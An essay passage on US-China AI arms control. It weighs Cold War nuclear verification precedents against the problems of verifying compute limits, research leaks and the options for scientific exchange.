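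The Corson panel's 1982 reasoning is less reassuring when applied to AI. It relied on the gap between hearing a result and learning how to use it, but an AI engineer who hears a good idea can sometimes try it the same week. Much unpublished work at the leading American companies probably meets all four of the panel's conditions for restricting research.

IFP estimates that the American lead over China in AI is about eight months and that the efficiency of training may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a Chinese company that learned eight months of better methods at once could do with its existing chips what would otherwise take about 4.6 times as many (10 to the power 8/12). No conference would reveal that much, and Chinese researchers will have found some of the methods themselves.

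Other channels probably leak more than scientific contact does. IFP warns that well-resourced states can already steal model weights. It also cites an industry estimate that the American lead would grow by about seven months if Chinese companies could no longer train their models on the outputs of American ones. In its 23 recommendations, IFP never calls for limits on conferences or visas. In the Pentagon's 1985 figures, too, open scientific channels supplied only a small share of the important acquisitions.

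Companies have commercial reasons to resist inspectors, whatever governments decide. American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

### Subjects that rivals can discuss

Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of AI safety research that rivals could share at acceptable risk. Joint work might advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They judged four subjects against these dangers:

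- **Verification** is one of the safer subjects, because it mostly confirms claims about a system and does not improve the system. Visitors might still learn about a data centre's security, or hide a flaw in the equipment that let their own country fake compliance. Publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the second danger.
- **Protocols**, such as a common standard for reporting incidents, are also fairly safe, since they mostly write down what both sides know.
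- **Shared infrastructure** is riskier, because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train a more capable model.
- **Evaluations** range from tests for false or biased answers, which give away little, to tests of hacking ability, which may require secret knowledge.

These are judgements, and the paper does not estimate how much good cooperation on each subject would do. It does give an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Academics already cooperate without waiting for governments. Since 2017 Americans have written more AI safety papers with researchers from China than with researchers from any other foreign country.

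### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

As in the Cold War, a government has little reason to restrain itself if it cannot check whether its rival is doing the same, and the people best able to design the checks know things that their governments or employers want to protect. Just as a country could try to hide a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in an underground cavity, it could now put a data centre underground or under water, where satellites would struggle to find it.

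AI researchers publish most of their work, so a ban on meetings would withhold less from a rival than secrecy about nuclear physics did in 1950. Companies hold most of what remains secret. Because an unreleased model belongs to a private firm, an American or Chinese official may know as little about it as Soviet diplomats at SALT knew about their own country's missiles. Government scientists meeting for talks would therefore lack much of the relevant knowledge, and travel rules that single out company staff affect the people who have it.

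Negotiators also have no good equivalent of the satellites that made SALT possible. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows the ABM Treaty's wording on national technical means, but while satellites can find a large data centre, they cannot show what its chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that one-sided monitoring is of limited use for rules about computing. An AI agreement could do without inspectors, as SALT I did, only if it limited data centres themselves, which would also restrict a great deal of harmless work.

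A seismometer measures something physical, and specialists from any country can check the reading. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable method shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Counting training operations is a substitute, but the capability that a given count represents changes over time, whereas a kiloton was the same in 1963 as in 1958. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ next year.

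Governments that wanted a lasting limit might therefore have to restrict research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a restriction, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, though some are not ready to use. Whistleblowing and interviews require inspectors to talk to staff. Inspectors could travel to China, as Americans once went to Moscow, but an engineer who has to report every foreign contact would be less likely to tell them anything useful. Whistleblowing and interviews also become less effective as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people will know about a violation.

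### Five years at the current pace

The test ban took five years, from the 1958 conference to the 1963 treaty. Talks that opened now and took as long would finish in late 2031. According to IFP, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 380-fold in five years, and a model limited to one-hour tasks when talks began would be handling tasks of more than nine working weeks when they ended. The trend may not last that long, but leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by about 2028. In a simple model from the research organisation METR, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

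The technical preparation might fit into that time. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, and that engineers might produce some of the external devices within months. Delay does more harm now than it did in the test-ban talks. Soviet diplomats kept scientists from examining new seismic data for ten months in 1959, but the data were just as relevant when the wait ended. A ten-month wait for exit approvals or visas would last longer than the whole American lead, and the engineers might return to find that the threshold they were testing no longer covered the models that worried them.

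Governments can also act without waiting for scientists. The pause in nuclear testing began within three months of the 1958 conference, with no control system in place. IFP expects that a hurried AI agreement would rely heavily on intelligence agencies, and that a reliable one made today would need blunt measures such as mass inspections or shutting down data centres. The most likely harm from limits on contact is therefore a cruder agreement, one that stops useful work along with dangerous work or that neither side can properly check. Some governments would refuse to sign such an agreement.

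### From closed to open contact

The most restrictive option is to end contact and depend on spies, satellites and published papers. This prevents leaks through conversation, but it also gives up information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Ending contact also leaves each country to build verification equipment that the other has never examined.

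Governments could instead hold modest official exchanges. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends sharing technical best practices on a few common dangers, without negotiating or discussing export controls, and including both senior officials and technical experts in each delegation. This matters because, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Such exchanges risk little, but they cannot show that anyone is keeping a promise. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* proposes starting with easy information-sharing and working up to technical cooperation, which would help only if the later stages arrived in time.

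At the other extreme, researchers could travel and talk freely about everything except classified work. This would be best for finding unexpected ideas and for building long friendships like those Velikhov drew on in 1985. But the United States would give up part of its lead in methods, and China would lose some control over people it considers strategic assets.

Contact limited by subject looks like the best compromise on present evidence. The governments would approve in advance a list of specialists to work on verification, using public models at an agreed site, and would promise not to delay their travel. Harack and colleagues also urge states to protect the ability of academics and civil society to discuss verification across borders. Each side would have to accept that visitors would learn something about its data centres. Official selection would also keep out some independent-minded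 people, as it did in Moscow. A fixed list can omit a subject that turns out to matter, as the academies' 1959 exchange agreement did with seismology.
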